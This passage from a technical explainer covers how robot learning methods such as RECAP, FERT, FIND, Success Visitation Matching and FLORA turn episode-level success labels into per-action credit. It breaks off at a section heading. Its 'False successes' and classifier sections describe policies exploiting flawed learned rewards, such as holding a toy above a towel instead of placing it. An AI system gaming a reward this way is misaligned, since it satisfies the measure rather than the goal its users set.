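RECAP, a method from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, uses a value function to rate the movements a robot made, whereas DGAC uses one to rank movements the robot never made. People label each recorded episode a success or a failure, and the value function learns from many such labels how much each short stretch of an episode helped. In *π*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) used RECAP to train a vision-language-action model that controls two robot arms to fold laundry, assemble boxes and make espresso.

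### From one label to a score for every action

RECAP first turns the label into a reward for every step of the episode:

- Each step before the last earns −1.
- The last step earns 0 if the episode succeeded.
- The last step earns −C_fail if the episode failed.

Amin and colleagues say only that C_fail is a large constant. With these rewards, a quick success scores higher than a slow one, and any failure scores very low.

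The value function V(oₜ) predicts the total reward from step t to the end, so −V(oₜ) is the expected remaining cost. If success is certain, this is simply the number of steps left. The advantage of the actions in the next N steps compares what happened with what the value function expected:

Aₜ = (rₜ + … + rₜ₊N₋₁) + V(oₜ₊N) − V(oₜ).

The bracket is the reward the robot collected during those steps, V(oₜ₊N) is what the value function expects from there on, and V(oₜ) is what it expected at the start. Suppose the expected remaining cost is 40 steps, and 25 after ten more steps. The values are then −40 and −25, the ten steps cost 10, and

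A = −10 − 25 + 40 = 5.

The robot did fifteen steps' worth of work in ten. If the predicted number of remaining steps had fallen only to 30, the advantage would have been 0, because the robot would have progressed at the expected pace. If the robot had dropped something and the prediction had risen to 60, the advantage would have been −30.

When RECAP trains on a particular task, N is 50. The arms receive 50 commands a second, so each action's score is based on about one second of movement. During pretraining, the window runs to the end of the episode, because the value function then runs only once per example. The score is then the final result minus the value function's prediction at that step, which is REINFORCE's R − b with a baseline that changes from step to step. This score is noisier than the one-second version because it includes everything that happened later in the episode.

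### How whole outcomes can rate a single grasp

Physical Intelligence (2025), in its post "π\*0.6", gives the example of a portafilter, the metal basket with a handle that holds the coffee in an espresso machine. If the robot grips the portafilter at the wrong angle, it may struggle later to insert it into the machine, even though the mistake was in the grasp.

Suppose the robot has made 200 attempts, half with a straight grasp and half with a tilted one. For illustration, C_fail is 1,000, and the table ignores the time penalty.

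| Moment | Attempts that succeeded | Expected cost of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Before the grasp | 130 of 200 | 350 |
| After a straight grasp | 90 of 100 | 100 |
| After a tilted grasp | 40 of 100 | 600 |

Nobody labelled the grasps, but the value function can still learn these averages because both kinds of grasp recur in attempts with different outcomes. A straight grasp then has an advantage of +250 and a tilted one −250.

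In 40 of the attempts, the robot gripped the portafilter badly but still succeeded. FeedTTA would reward those grasps along with every other action in the episode. RECAP assigns −250 to the grasp and +600 to the later actions that recovered from it. These add up to 350, which is how much better the attempt went than the value function predicted at the start.

If the windows follow one another without gaps, each intermediate value is added once and subtracted once, so the sum is always R − V(o₀), the reward for the whole episode minus the initial expectation. The person's label therefore determines the total credit for an episode, which RECAP divides among the actions based on the other episodes.

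Household robots rarely see exactly the same scene twice, so the value function has to recognise similar ones. It is a neural network with 670 million parameters, initialised from a pretrained vision-language model. It trains on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations before training on the robot's own attempts. It can therefore treat two tilted grasps as the same situation even if the cups in the background differ. It outputs probabilities over 201 ranges of value, so it can represent a moment after which most attempts finish quickly but a few fail.

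### When the value function is wrong

If the portafilter has slipped behind the machine only once, the value function has just one label for that situation, and its estimate relies on the situations that look most similar. That estimate could be much too high or much too low.

A robot that rarely fails provides few examples of what leads to failure. In the simplest laundry task, over 90% of attempts succeeded after the first round of training. Another 300 attempts at that rate would include fewer than 30 failures, possibly with many different causes. The value function can still learn how long each stage usually takes, and the second round mainly made the robot faster.

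RECAP can attribute a failure to the wrong action when the camera images don't show the mistake. Suppose the robot packs the coffee too loosely but leaves the surface smooth. The images look the same as after good packing, so the value doesn't fall until the coffee runs through too fast. By then the robot is only waiting, and RECAP attributes the failure to the waiting. Amin and colleagues assume that each observation contains everything relevant to what happens next, and they acknowledge that this is not true in general.

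The value also depends on who was in control during the recorded episodes. RECAP trains the value function on all the data for a task, including episodes where a person took over. If people usually free a jammed portafilter and the attempt then counts as a success, the value function will learn that a jam is fairly harmless, which would not be true for a robot working without a helper.

### Telling the policy which actions were better

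RECAP uses *advantage conditioning*. It marks each recorded action as better or worse by comparing its advantage with a threshold, then trains the policy to imitate all the actions, with the mark included in the prompt as "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative". When the robot operates, the prompt always contains "Advantage: positive".

Bayes' rule gives the effect of asking for better actions:

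π(a | better, o) = π(a | o) · P(better | a, o) / P(better | o).

Suppose the robot used straight and tilted grasps equally often, and an imperfect value function labeled 80% of the straight grasps and 20% of the tilted ones as better. A policy trained on these labels will choose a straight grasp 80% of the time when conditioned on the "better" label, up from 50%.

RECAP can also leave out the mark in 30% of the training examples, so that the same model learns what the robot does on average. It can then exaggerate the difference between the average behavior and the behavior marked as better by raising the ratio P(better | a, o) / P(better | o) to a power β. With β = 2, the straight grasp would rise to 94%. Amin and colleagues mostly use β = 1, because high values can make the robot's movements too aggressive.

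An action counts as "better" if it clears a threshold, which is set for each task. In most tasks, the threshold is set so that about 40% of the actions in the robot's own attempts count as better. For T-shirts and shorts, where the robot already succeeded often but worked slowly, it is set so that only about 10% count.

A strict threshold can favour risky actions, because the advantage of a recorded action includes its luck. Suppose the robot separates stuck cardboard sheets by peeling or tugging, and uses each method equally often. Peeling always saves 2 steps compared with expectation. Tugging saves 6 steps half the time and loses 10 the other half, so it loses 2 on average. With the threshold at 0, RECAP marks every peel and half the tugs as better, and the new policy peels 67% of the time. With the threshold at 4, RECAP marks only the lucky tugs as better, and the new policy always tugs.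 The same kind of error makes HER choose the route with the locked door. A one-second window limits how much luck the advantage includes, but cannot remove it.

#### Why not a policy gradient?

A policy gradient such as REINFORCE needs the probability of each action. The model in RECAP produces movements by *flow matching*, which gradually turns random noise into a movement, and the exact probability of that movement is impractical to compute. Policy-gradient methods also work best on attempts by the current policy, whereas RECAP has to learn from old demonstrations, earlier policies and people's corrections. Advantage conditioning avoids both problems because it is ordinary imitation with one more input.

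AWR, which imitates better actions more strongly, would also work with such a model, but it gives poor actions so little weight that it wastes much of the data. With advantage conditioning, the model can still learn how grasps work from a clumsy grasp, as long as that grasp is labeled as a poor action.

#### Human takeovers

An expert may watch some of the robot's attempts and take control when it makes a mistake. RECAP marks all the expert's actions as better, whatever the value function estimates, but still uses those estimates to mark the robot's own actions in the same episode. In *π*0.6*, the robotics conference version of the paper, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that experts' actions are not always the best and that taking over can disrupt the task. They use corrections to fix large mistakes and to show the robot solutions it would not have found. They rely on the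 robot's own attempts to improve speed and fine detail.

After each round of attempts, RECAP retrains both networks from their pretrained versions on all the task data so far, instead of continuing from the previous round. Amin and colleagues found that this prevents the drift that can build up over several rounds, and that it takes an average of about 200 hours on a high-end graphics processor.

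### Results on laundry, boxes and espresso

People judged each attempt on several criteria, such as how well the robot folded a garment and where it put the garment, and the researchers combined these judgements into one label. The attempt also had to finish within a time limit. This assessment is more careful than a user's casual yes or no.

The table compares the final policies with policies trained on demonstrations of the same task, except for boxes, where the doubling came in the second round. Throughput is the number of successes per hour.

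| Task | Time limit | The robot's own attempts | Attempts with corrections | Change in throughput |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and shorts | 200 s | 300 in each of two rounds | None | Up by half |
| Varied laundry | 500 s | 450 | 287 | More than doubled |
| Espresso | 200 s | 414 | 429 | More than doubled |
| Box assembly | 600 s | 600 in each of two rounds | 360 in each round | Doubled in the second round |

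The failure rate on varied laundry and espresso fell by about half. Success rates reached 90% or more on every task except varied laundry, which the researchers scored on button-up shirts, one of the hardest garments. Most remaining failures in box assembly happened because the robot ran out of time. Throughput on boxes fell after the first round of training, then rose in the second.

Physical Intelligence's post reports a larger improvement for espresso, with the success rate more than doubling. If the rate ended at 90%, it must have started below 45%, and failures would have fallen to less than a fifth of their former level, not to half. The post and the paper cannot both be right if they describe the same comparison.

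The company also ran the robots for long periods. The robots made espresso from 5:30 a.m. to 11:30 p.m., folded 50 unfamiliar garments in a new home, and assembled 59 boxes for chocolates in a factory.

#### What the comparisons isolate

Amin and colleagues trained policies with AWR and PPO, a common policy-gradient method, on the same T-shirt data. PPO was stable only when they limited it to very small changes to the policy, and it performed poorly. AWR achieved a reasonable success rate but was much slower. Neither improved much on the policy trained on demonstrations.

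The 2025 paper also tested training only on demonstrations and corrections, without the robot's own attempts. This version did worse on T-shirts. But the paper lists no corrections for T-shirts, so the comparison may show only that practice adds something to demonstrations. The same test would be more informative on espresso, where half the episodes contain corrections.

They also tested whether RECAP could remove a specific fault. Each T-shirt was laid out in a way that often made the robot fold it with the collar facing down. Two rounds of 600 attempts raised the success rate to 97%. The main text attributes this entirely to the robot's own practice, but the 2025 appendix lists 658 episodes with corrections for the same test. If the training used them, people had shown the robot how to fix the fault.

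Neither version of the paper compares RECAP with a policy trained without a value function on the same episodes, with every action marked "better" after a success and "worse" after a failure. That comparison would best test the credit assignment, because it would show how much the scores for individual moments contribute. AWR and PPO can't show this, because they used the same value function as RECAP and differed only in how they trained the policy on it.

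### Other groups' versions of RECAP

In Chen and colleagues' comparison with DGAC, RECAP without human corrections did much better than imitation alone, so the method can help outside Physical Intelligence and with little data. But it had only one more success than AWR in 75 trials. Amin and colleagues found that AWR fell behind mainly on speed, which Chen and colleagues' success rates don't measure, so the two results don't conflict.

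*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) reports a larger test. Tsinghua University and the companies Infinigence AI and AgiBot built the system it describes, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Tsinghua, Infinigence AI et AgiBot entraînent 96 robots réels à apprendre* (2026). The researchers first trained a policy for each of five tasks on demonstrations and corrections. They then trained separate copies with RECAP and with their own method, FERT, and gave each policy 120 trials on two robots that had not supplied training data. Six people also did the tasks by remote control.

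| Task | Starting policy | RECAP | FERT | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putting flowers in a vase | 98.3% | 95.0% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Folding a T-shirt | 85.8% | 91.7% | 98.3% | 82.5% |
| Handling a phone and its charger | 60.0% | 82.5% | 97.5% | 71.7% |
| Assembling a stool | 81.7% | 85.0% | 93.3% | 83.3% |
| Packing a phone in its box | 79.2% | 75.0% | 98.3% | 75.0% |

RECAP improved on the starting policy in three tasks and did worse in two. Only the 22-point gain on the charger task is too large to attribute to chance.

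This was a reduced form of RECAP, with one round of training instead of several, a small value function trained separately for each task, and a starting policy that had never seen the better-or-worse marks. The results suggest that the basic recipe gives uneven gains without Physical Intelligence's large-scale pretraining, but they don't show whether the full method would too.

### Learning across 96 robots

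FERT works without a value function. Operators label each attempt a success or a failure and reset the scene, and the policy imitates only actions from successful attempts. The failures determine which of those actions it practises most:

1. FERT takes about three seconds of a failed attempt, ending a third of a second before the recording stops.
2. It searches the successful attempts, from all the robots, for the ten that contain the most similar stretch. It compares image features and joint positions, and allows for differences in speed.
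3. It adds a second before and after each matching stretch, and makes the policy train on those actions more often.

If a robot fails to get the second flower into the vase, FERT finds other robots' successful insertions of that flower. It gets information about individual steps both from these matches and from when the failed attempt ended. This works well if the attempt stops soon after the mistake. But in the portafilter example, FERT would find successful insertions even though the robot needs practice at grasping.

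With matching, FERT reached 86.7% on phone packing with 16 robots. When it instead imitated all successes equally, it reached only 64.2%, 15 points below the starting policy. In theory, imitating fresh successes in small steps is equivalent to REINFORCE with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, so it should improve the policy. But here the data also came from older versions of the policy, and training ran for hours.

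Some of the effect may be due to variation between training runs. When the researchers made FERT forget earlier matches slightly faster, the score fell from 86.7% to 70.8%, a surprisingly large change for a minor setting.

#### More robots, more labels

The researchers kept the collection time per robot the same and varied the number of robots packing phones:

| Robots | Success rate after FERT |
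|---|---|
| 4 | 50.8% |
| 8 | 70.8% |
| 16 | 86.7% |
| 32 | 92.5% |
| 64 | 95.0% |
| 96 | 98.3% |

FERT with four or eight robots made the starting policy worse, lowering its success rate from 79.2%. This is probably because a small collection of successes contains too few good matches for the failures.

The 96 robots recorded 9,834 attempts in just under seven hours of work, or about 100 each, so eight robots would record about 820 at that rate. RECAP reached 75.0%, slightly more than FERT with eight robots, using 458 new attempts at this task and 978 earlier ones with many corrections. FERT's large lead in the main comparison may therefore come mostly from having far more attempts rather than from a better way of assigning credit.

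FERT needs no new demonstrations or corrections once it has a starting policy, but people still have to give each attempt one label and put the phone, charger and box back in place. Collecting nearly 10,000 labels for a single task is realistic for a factory, but a household giving five a day would need more than five years.

### FIND: practising what the robot cannot yet do

*Find Something You Can't Do* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) removes most of this human work with a system called FIND. After each attempt, FIND leaves the objects where they are and uses a vision-language model to identify which tasks from a fixed list are now possible in the scene. If the robot has just put a cube into a bowl, for example, it can practise taking it out.

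When choosing a task, FIND weights each possible one by 1 − p, with a small minimum, where p is the robot's success rate over its last 20 attempts at that task. If the robot succeeds at three possible tasks 90%, 50% and 20% of the time, they get about 7%, 36% and 57% of the practice. The rule assumes that the robot can already do each task sometimes, because a task it could never complete would get the most practice and yield no successes to learn from.

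The vision-language model also labels success by comparing images from before and after the attempt. A small policy learns from these labels to add limited corrections to the movements of a frozen vision-language-action model. As in RECAP, a learned estimate of future reward turns the final label into a signal for individual actions. FIND's estimate scores each action in a given situation, whereas RECAP scores situations and takes the difference between their scores.

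Across eight tasks, the success rate rose from 55% to 71.9%, as judged by people who did no labelling during training. In one six-hour run, the robot made 456 attempts. People stepped in 30 times to restore the scene, about once every 12 minutes, and gave no success labels.

The labels are easy to obtain, but some will be wrong. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested vision-language models as judges of 2,197 real robot attempts. The models reached an average balanced accuracy of 0.77, which is the mean of their accuracy on successes and on failures. If a judge were right 77% of the time on both, and the robot succeeded in 55% of attempts, about one in five attempts labelled successful would have failed. FIND's judge may do better, because it sees the scene before and after and has only a short list of tasks to assess. But its errors would affect both the reward and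 the choice of what to practise. If the judge kept marking a task as failed after the robot had mastered it, FIND would keep sending the robot back to it.

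## Learning a reward for every moment: success matching and video models

RECAP keeps the user's label as the reward and learns to predict it. A robot can also learn a process reward, which scores progress at every moment of an episode. Researchers have built such rewards from the robot's own successful episodes and from pretrained vision-language models that watch the recording. Both kinds can give the robot feedback on an action long before the episode ends, but they can also reward behavior that only looks like progress.

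### A classifier as the reward

The simplest learned reward is a classifier that estimates how likely a camera image is to show the finished task. The user supplies pictures of the finished task, such as a mug on its coaster, instead of demonstrations. The training algorithm uses log p(success | image) as the reward at each step. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (Singh, Yang et al., 2019) points out that this reward often rises smoothly as the robot approaches the goal, so the robot gets useful feedback before its first success.

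The classifier also needs pictures of failure. If these come from a robot that moves at random, the classifier learns only to tell finished tasks from random movements. A robot in training soon reaches situations that resemble neither, where the classifier's output can be badly wrong. Reinforcement learning favours whatever earns a high reward, so it steers the robot towards situations that the classifier wrongly labels as success. For example, if the coaster is covered only in the pictures of success, the classifier may label a gripper held over it as success, and the robot then learns to hold its gripper there.

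*Variational Inverse Control with Events* (Fu, Singh and colleagues, 2018) describes VICE, a method that counters this by taking the failures from the policy itself. The policy acts, the classifier learns to distinguish the resulting states from the examples of success, and the policy trains on the updated reward. Once the robot starts holding its gripper over the coaster, those images join the failures and the reward for them falls. In one simulated test, a four-legged robot had to crawl to a point 3 metres away. It ended an average of 2.71 metres from the goal with a classifier trained only once, and 0.64 metres with VICE. With a reward for actually reaching the goal, it ended 1.61 metres away, but there were only five runs and they varied widely, so VICE may not be better than that reward.

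VICE depends entirely on the examples the user supplies at the start, and Fu and colleagues used between 500 and 10,000. Singh and colleagues needed fewer because their robot also asks questions. At regular intervals, it shows the user the image the classifier has scored highest since the last question and asks whether it shows a success. Asking about the images the classifier was least sure of worked less well, because the policy exploits failures that the classifier mistakenly gives high scores. With 25 to 75 answers per run, a physical arm learned in one to four hours to push a mug onto a coaster, put a book on a shelf or drape a cloth over an object.

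A classifier can also be too accurate. *Self-Improving Robots* (2023) explains that if the classifier easily separates goal images from all others, the reward barely changes until the robot reaches the goal, making it little better than an outcome reward. The system therefore makes the training images harder to classify, for instance by blending and shifting them.

In *Replacing Rewards with Examples*, Eysenbach, Levine and Salakhutdinov (2021) train a classifier to predict future success. Its output for a state s and action a is C(s, a), and the ratio C / (1 − C) estimates the probability of future success, with later successes counting for less. The target for C is 1 for the user's examples of success. For any other recorded step, the target ratio is γw, where w is the ratio at the next step and γ is a discount slightly below 1. If w is 0.6 and γ is 0.9, the target ratio is 0.54 one step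 earlier and about 0.49 a step before that.

Like RECAP, this *recursive classification* produces a value function, but it learns from examples of success instead of labelled episodes. In simulation, it learned to pick up a hammer and knock in a nail, which VICE and other earlier methods could not do. But if a person usually tidies things onto eye-level shelves, most of their examples will show those shelves, and the robot may wrongly infer that high shelves are better.

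### Success Visitation Matching

Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL*, use the robot's own labelled episodes instead of examples that the user prepares. Their method, Success Visitation Matching (SVM), keeps the successful and failed episodes in separate collections and compares how often each action occurs in the two. The reward for action a in state s at step h is

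r(s, a) = r_out(s) + λ · clip( log [ w⁺(s, a) / w⁻(s, a) ], β ).

Here r_out is 1 when the robot completes the task and 0 otherwise. w⁺ is the share of successful episodes in which the robot took action a in state s at that step, and w⁻ is the same share for failed episodes. Clipping keeps the logarithm between −β and β, and λ sets its weight.

Suppose an agent has made 20 attempts to reach the study in the example house, and half succeeded. Eight of the successes and two of the failures went through the living room, and the rest went into the kitchen. With λ = 0.05 and β = 20, which Tsao and colleagues used in their main simulations, the added rewards are:

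| Decision | Share of successes | Share of failures | Log ratio after clipping | Added reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enter the corridor | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Turn into the living room | 80% | 20% | 1.39 | +0.07 |
| Turn into the kitchen | 20% | 80% | −1.39 | −0.07 |
| Stop in the kitchen | 0% | 80% | −20 | −1 |

Entering the corridor brings no penalty, whereas FeedTTA would have made it less likely after every failure. The user gave only 20 yes-or-no answers, and the information about each turn comes from comparing the episodes.

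A robot with a camera almost never sees exactly the same image twice, so it can't count visits this way. SVM instead trains a classifier, the discriminator, to tell whether a step came from a successful or a failed episode. If the classifier is trained on equal numbers of steps from each and outputs f, then f / (1 − f) estimates w⁺ / w⁻. An output of 0.8 gives log(0.8 / 0.2) = 1.39, the same as counting gave for the living room. Equal numbers matter when successes are rare. Without them, learning made little or no progress on three of seven tasks in one simulated kitchen.

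The discriminator keeps training as new episodes arrive, which makes it harder to exploit. If the robot learns to hover over the coaster, the user labels those episodes as failures and the reward for hovering falls. VICE would also lower that reward, but it counts everything the policy does as failure, even when the policy succeeds, whereas SVM adds new successes to its collection of successes.

### Adding rewards without changing the goal

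A reward for progress can change the robot's best strategy. If the agent in the example house earned a point every time it entered the kitchen, it could earn more by walking back and forth between the kitchen and the corridor than by finding the lamp.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that a particular kind of added reward avoids this. *Potential-based shaping* assigns a number Φ, the potential, to every state. For a move from s to s′, it adds

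F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

In this example, γ = 1 and the potentials are 0 for the hall, 1 for the corridor, 2 each for the kitchen and living room, and 3 for the study. Stopping ends the episode, and the end state has a potential of 0. Each move towards the study then adds a point, each move away subtracts one, and stopping subtracts the current room's potential.

| Route | Added rewards | Total |
|---|---|---|
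| Corridor, kitchen, stop | 1 + 1 − 2 | 0 |
| Corridor, kitchen, study, stop | 1 + 1 + 1 − 3 | 0 |
| Corridor, living room, study, stop | 1 + 1 + 1 − 3 | 0 |
| Corridor, kitchen, corridor, living room, study, stop | 1 + 1 − 1 + 1 + 1 − 3 | 0 |

For any route through states s₀, s₁, …, s_T, the total is

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_T₋₁)] = Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

Every potential in between appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so it cancels. Since every episode ends at a potential of 0, the shaping rewards add up to −Φ(s₀), which is fixed before the agent moves. The same cancellation works with γ below 1 if later rewards are discounted. The shaping therefore changes every policy's expected total by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same, even when actions have random results. But the agent now gets feedback as soon as it enters the corridor.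 RECAP's advantage has the same form, with the value function as the potential.

#### What SVM guarantees

SVM's added rewards are not differences in potential, and they don't cancel. In the example with 20 attempts, a successful trip through the living room earns 0.14 more than one through the kitchen. Tsao and colleagues therefore need a different argument, which gives a weaker guarantee.

They assume that actions have fixed results. If the agent reaches a state from which it can no longer succeed in time, that state at that step can't appear in any successful episode, so the agent loses the full λβ at every remaining step. With ten steps left, it gets exactly −10λβ. If it can still succeed, it gets 1 for doing so and loses at most λβ per step, for a total of at least 1 − 10λβ. Choosing to fail is therefore never worthwhile, and any policy that maximises the SVM reward also maximises the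 outcome reward.

The reverse isn't true. In this example, going through the kitchen to the study is optimal under the outcome reward but not under the SVM reward. The theorem also covers only optimal policies. A suboptimal policy that lingers in promising places and never finishes could score higher under the SVM reward than one that succeeds half the time. Potential-based shaping would still rank the policy that sometimes succeeds higher.

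If actions have random results, the SVM reward can change which policy is best. Suppose one route always succeeds, another succeeds 95% of the time, and the added rewards along the second total 0.1 more on average. The first route is better under the outcome reward, but the second is better under the SVM reward, by 1.05 to 1. A difference of 0.1 is small, since one step can add or subtract as much as 1 in the main simulations. The proof also assumes exact counts at every step, while the experiments use a neural network that doesn't distinguish between steps.

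### How much SVM helps

In practice, the weaker guarantee didn't prevent high success rates. Tsao and colleagues tested SVM on 16 LIBERO tasks set in three simulated kitchens. The pretrained policy succeeded in 1% to 55% of attempts, depending on the task. They improved it either by adding a small learned correction to each movement or by learning to choose the random noise from which the policy generates its movements. With SVM, both methods ended above 80% success in all three kitchens. With the outcome reward alone, the correction method either needed at least twice as much practice or ended at a much lower success rate.

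On three tasks in another simulator, RoboCasa, SVM reached about 90% success, while the outcome reward alone brought no improvement. On four tasks where π₀, a vision-language-action model with 3.3 billion parameters, started at 10% to 30%, SVM brought it to 90% with about half as much practice as the outcome reward needed.

A person marked the successes while a physical robot arm practised putting corn in a pot, opening a drawer and covering a knife with a cloth. The robot reached a success rate of over 80% on all three tasks, in about an hour to an hour and a half each. With the outcome reward alone, it failed to learn the first two. Each rate comes from 20 trials, so a measured 80% is compatible with a true rate from about 60% to 90%.

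The failed episodes contribute a lot. When Tsao and colleagues replaced some of them with successes, the robot learned more slowly. Simply imitating the successful episodes during training also worked less well than SVM.

The user's labels add less when the robot starts with good examples. On two simpler simulated tasks with 200 human demonstrations, SVM did no better than GAIL, an older method that compares the robot's behaviour with the demonstrations and ignores the outcome labels.

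### FLORA: a model that scores the recording

A pretrained vision-language model can supply a process reward without any earlier episodes from the robot. Leng, Man and colleagues (2026), in *FLORA*, describe a set of models from NVIDIA for labelling robot videos. The reward model has 27 billion parameters, and the researchers trained it on human judgements. It gives three kinds of reward, depending on the prompt:

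- **Outcome:** a score from 1 for complete failure to 5 for complete success.
- **Dense:** a label of normal, suboptimal or failure for every half-second.
- **Rubric:** points for each item on a list that the user writes for the task.

The dense labels take later events into account. If a robot grips a bottle badly and drops it two seconds later, the later frames can show that the grip was a mistake. The grip still counts as a mistake if the robot recovers. RECAP does something similar with a tilted portafilter, but FLORA needs only the one recording.

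On 2,831 episodes with human scores, FLORA's outcome scores were off by an average of 0.40 points, compared with 0.55 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 0.67 for the specialised reward model from *RoboReward* (2026). FLORA's lead comes from attempts that completed part of the task. For example, one robot was told to knock a bottle off the table but only toppled it. People and FLORA both scored the attempt 3, while Astra scored it 1.

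Finding the moment of failure is much harder. Leng and colleagues compared the dense labels with people's labels at 4,861 moments in 40 recordings. FLORA detected 53.3% of the 300 failed moments but also marked about 11% of the 3,942 normal ones as failures. With roughly 160 correct alarms and 430 false ones, a robot trained on these labels would often learn to avoid good movements. Yet none of the ten general-purpose models detected more than 11.7% of the failed moments, and Astra detected none.

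FLORA also scores 98.9 out of 100 on a test of whether its estimate of progress rises with time in successful episodes. The score is weak evidence that FLORA can judge progress, because an estimate that rose at a constant rate would score 100.

The rubric is the most direct way for a user to tell the model what counts as progress. A rubric for the example house might give 0.2 for entering the corridor, 0.4 for passing the sofa and 0.4 for stopping at the lamp. A robot that went through the kitchen without passing the sofa would score only 0.6, even though it reached the lamp. On 40 robot-arm episodes with rubrics, FLORA's error was 6.5 on the benchmark's scale, nearly twice Astra's 3.6 but lower than the errors of the nine other general-purpose models.

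None of these tests measures how much a robot improves when it trains on FLORA's rewards.

### Finding the furthest point a failed attempt reached

*Phase-and-First-Arrival VLM Feedback for Sparse-Reward Reinforcement Learning in Surgical Manipulation* (Liuchen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses much less feedback from a vision-language model. The researchers divide each task into ordered phases, such as approaching a needle, gripping it and lifting it. The model, GPT-5.4, receives a page of images from one attempt and outputs the furthest phase the robot reached, when the robot first reached it, and a confidence level. A robot that lifts a needle and then drops it can therefore earn credit for the lift.

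The method discards answers with a confidence below 0.70 and attempts that made no progress. For the rest, it adds to the recorded reward

g_k / |W| at every step in W,

where g_k is the total credit for phase k and W is a window extending ten steps either side of the estimated arrival. A grip earns 0.20 in total, a lift 0.55 and a completed task 0.90. If the robot first lifted the needle at step 40, each of the 21 steps from 30 to 50 would earn about 0.026. Anything that happened later, including the drop, would earn nothing.

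A new policy then trains on a mix of these recordings and its own attempts. It imitates recorded actions near the estimated arrival most strongly, but only if its learned estimate of future reward is at least as high for them as for its own choices. Its own attempts receive only the ordinary outcome reward.

This method averaged a 75.2% success rate across five simulated tasks, compared with 12.3% for the outcome reward alone and 52.1% for a reward based on CLIP, an older model that measures how well an image matches a text. In a separate comparison, GPT-5.4 saw the same images but gave each attempt a single score. Success was 76.8% with the single score and 84.2% with the phase and arrival time.

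The timing of the credit also mattered on a physical robot that learned to pick up a block. After training on 97 recorded attempts and a little practice of its own, the robot succeeded in 18 of 20 trials. It succeeded in 6 when the same credit was spread evenly over each recorded attempt, and in 11 when every frame received a score.

These gains came despite many errors in the model's answers. In simulation, it identified the correct phase in only 33% to 58% of attempts, depending on the task, though it was within one phase in 73% to 91%. Its arrival times were off by an average of 8 to 25 steps, so on some tasks the ten-step margin must often have missed the event. With the true phases from the simulator, average success was 88.6%, 13.4 points higher.

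The recordings also have to contain useful behavior. The new policy reached 84.8% with recordings from a partly trained robot that had learned from a detailed hand-written reward, but only 33.7% with recordings of random movements. On a task of passing a peg between two grippers, only 21.7% of the better recordings ended in success, but the new policy succeeded 73.4% of the time, so it had evidently learned a good deal from the partial successes.

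### Comparing the attempt with a generated video

*Dual-Granularity Contrastive Reward via Generated Episodic Guidance for Efficient Embodied RL* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces DEG, which rewards a robot for following a generated video of the task instead of asking a model to judge the attempt. DEG adapts a video generator to a task using three to five expert videos. At the start of each episode, the generator takes the first camera image and produces a video of the robot completing the task from there. The robot earns one part of the reward for moving closer to the next target frame, and the other for closely matching a later frame than any it has matched before. The second part helps with precise contact, such as hooking the gripper behind a drawer handle.

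DEG combined with an outcome reward matched hand-written process rewards on most of the 16 simulated tasks. It also sped up learning on two tasks with a physical arm. Its main drawback is that generating a video for every episode is slow.

### False successes

An error in a reward can do more harm than an error of the same size in an evaluation, because the policy learns to repeat the behavior that was wrongly rewarded. In an example from *RoboReward*, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model designed for robots, gave full marks to a robot that held a toy monkey above a towel instead of placing it on the towel. Suppose a robot succeeds at placing the toy 30% of the time but at holding it above the towel 95% of the time. If both earn full marks, holding the toy earns about three times as much reward on average, and the robot will learn to stop placing it.

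*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) observed this during training on a nut-assembly task. The vision-language model's rewards rose steadily, but the robot never completed the task. *SOLE-R1* (2026) found that the same pattern was the main cause of failure with general-purpose models such as GPT-5 and Gemini. The models missed brief events, misjudged partly visible objects and rewarded states that only looked like success, such as a part held in line with its hole but not inserted.

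Models also score real successes too low. The same Gemini model gave 2 out of 5 to a robot that had opened a drawer as asked. This slows learning, but it is less dangerous than a false success because training doesn't push the robot toward behavior that earns a low reward. SOLE-R1's own reward model fails mostly in this way, giving rewards too weak or noisy to learn from.

A stricter threshold produces fewer false successes but more missed ones. *VLAW* (2026) reports that its judge approved too many failures when it answered only yes or no. The system now accepts a "yes" only if the model gives that word a probability above 0.8, which greatly reduced the false successes. But the judge had already missed 7 of 22 real successes before this change, and a higher threshold can't recover any of them.

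Liuchen and colleagues avoid much of the danger by applying the model only to recordings made before training. The model's mistakes can still credit the wrong action, but training can't push the policy toward new behaviour that exploits them, because the policy's own attempts receive only the true outcome reward.

### Successes or a pretrained judge

SVM can't score anything until the robot has succeeded once. On the hardest LIBERO task, where the starting policy succeeded 1% of the time, the 20 attempts that Tsao and colleagues collected before training had an 18% chance of including a success. A vision-language model can reward a good grip in the first attempt.

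But a vision-language model's progress scores depend on what it learned from other people's videos and labels. Suppose a user wants mugs stored upside down. If the robot stores one upright, the user answers "no", and SVM's discriminator gradually learns to give higher rewards to movements that turn the mug over. A pretrained model is likely to keep giving upright mugs high scores unless the user mentions the preference in the instruction or rubric. However, the discriminator can also learn accidental differences between successes and failures. If the robot succeeds more often when the mug starts nearby, the discriminator may reward the robot for starting near the mug, which the robot can't control.

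Tsao and colleagues compared the two sources on the LIBERO tasks. Their pretrained judge was GVL, which uses Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate task progress from shuffled frames of an attempt. SVM learned faster and reached higher success rates. But the policy could already do every task occasionally, so the comparison doesn't show which source is better for a robot that has never succeeded.

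## What outcomes alone can and cannot determine

RECAP and SVM both turn one label per episode into a score for every action. Outcomes alone usually can't determine how much reward each step earned. A robot can still often learn to act well from outcomes, because many different sets of step rewards favour the same behaviour, but it may need far more episodes than a household will provide.

### Two totals and five unknowns

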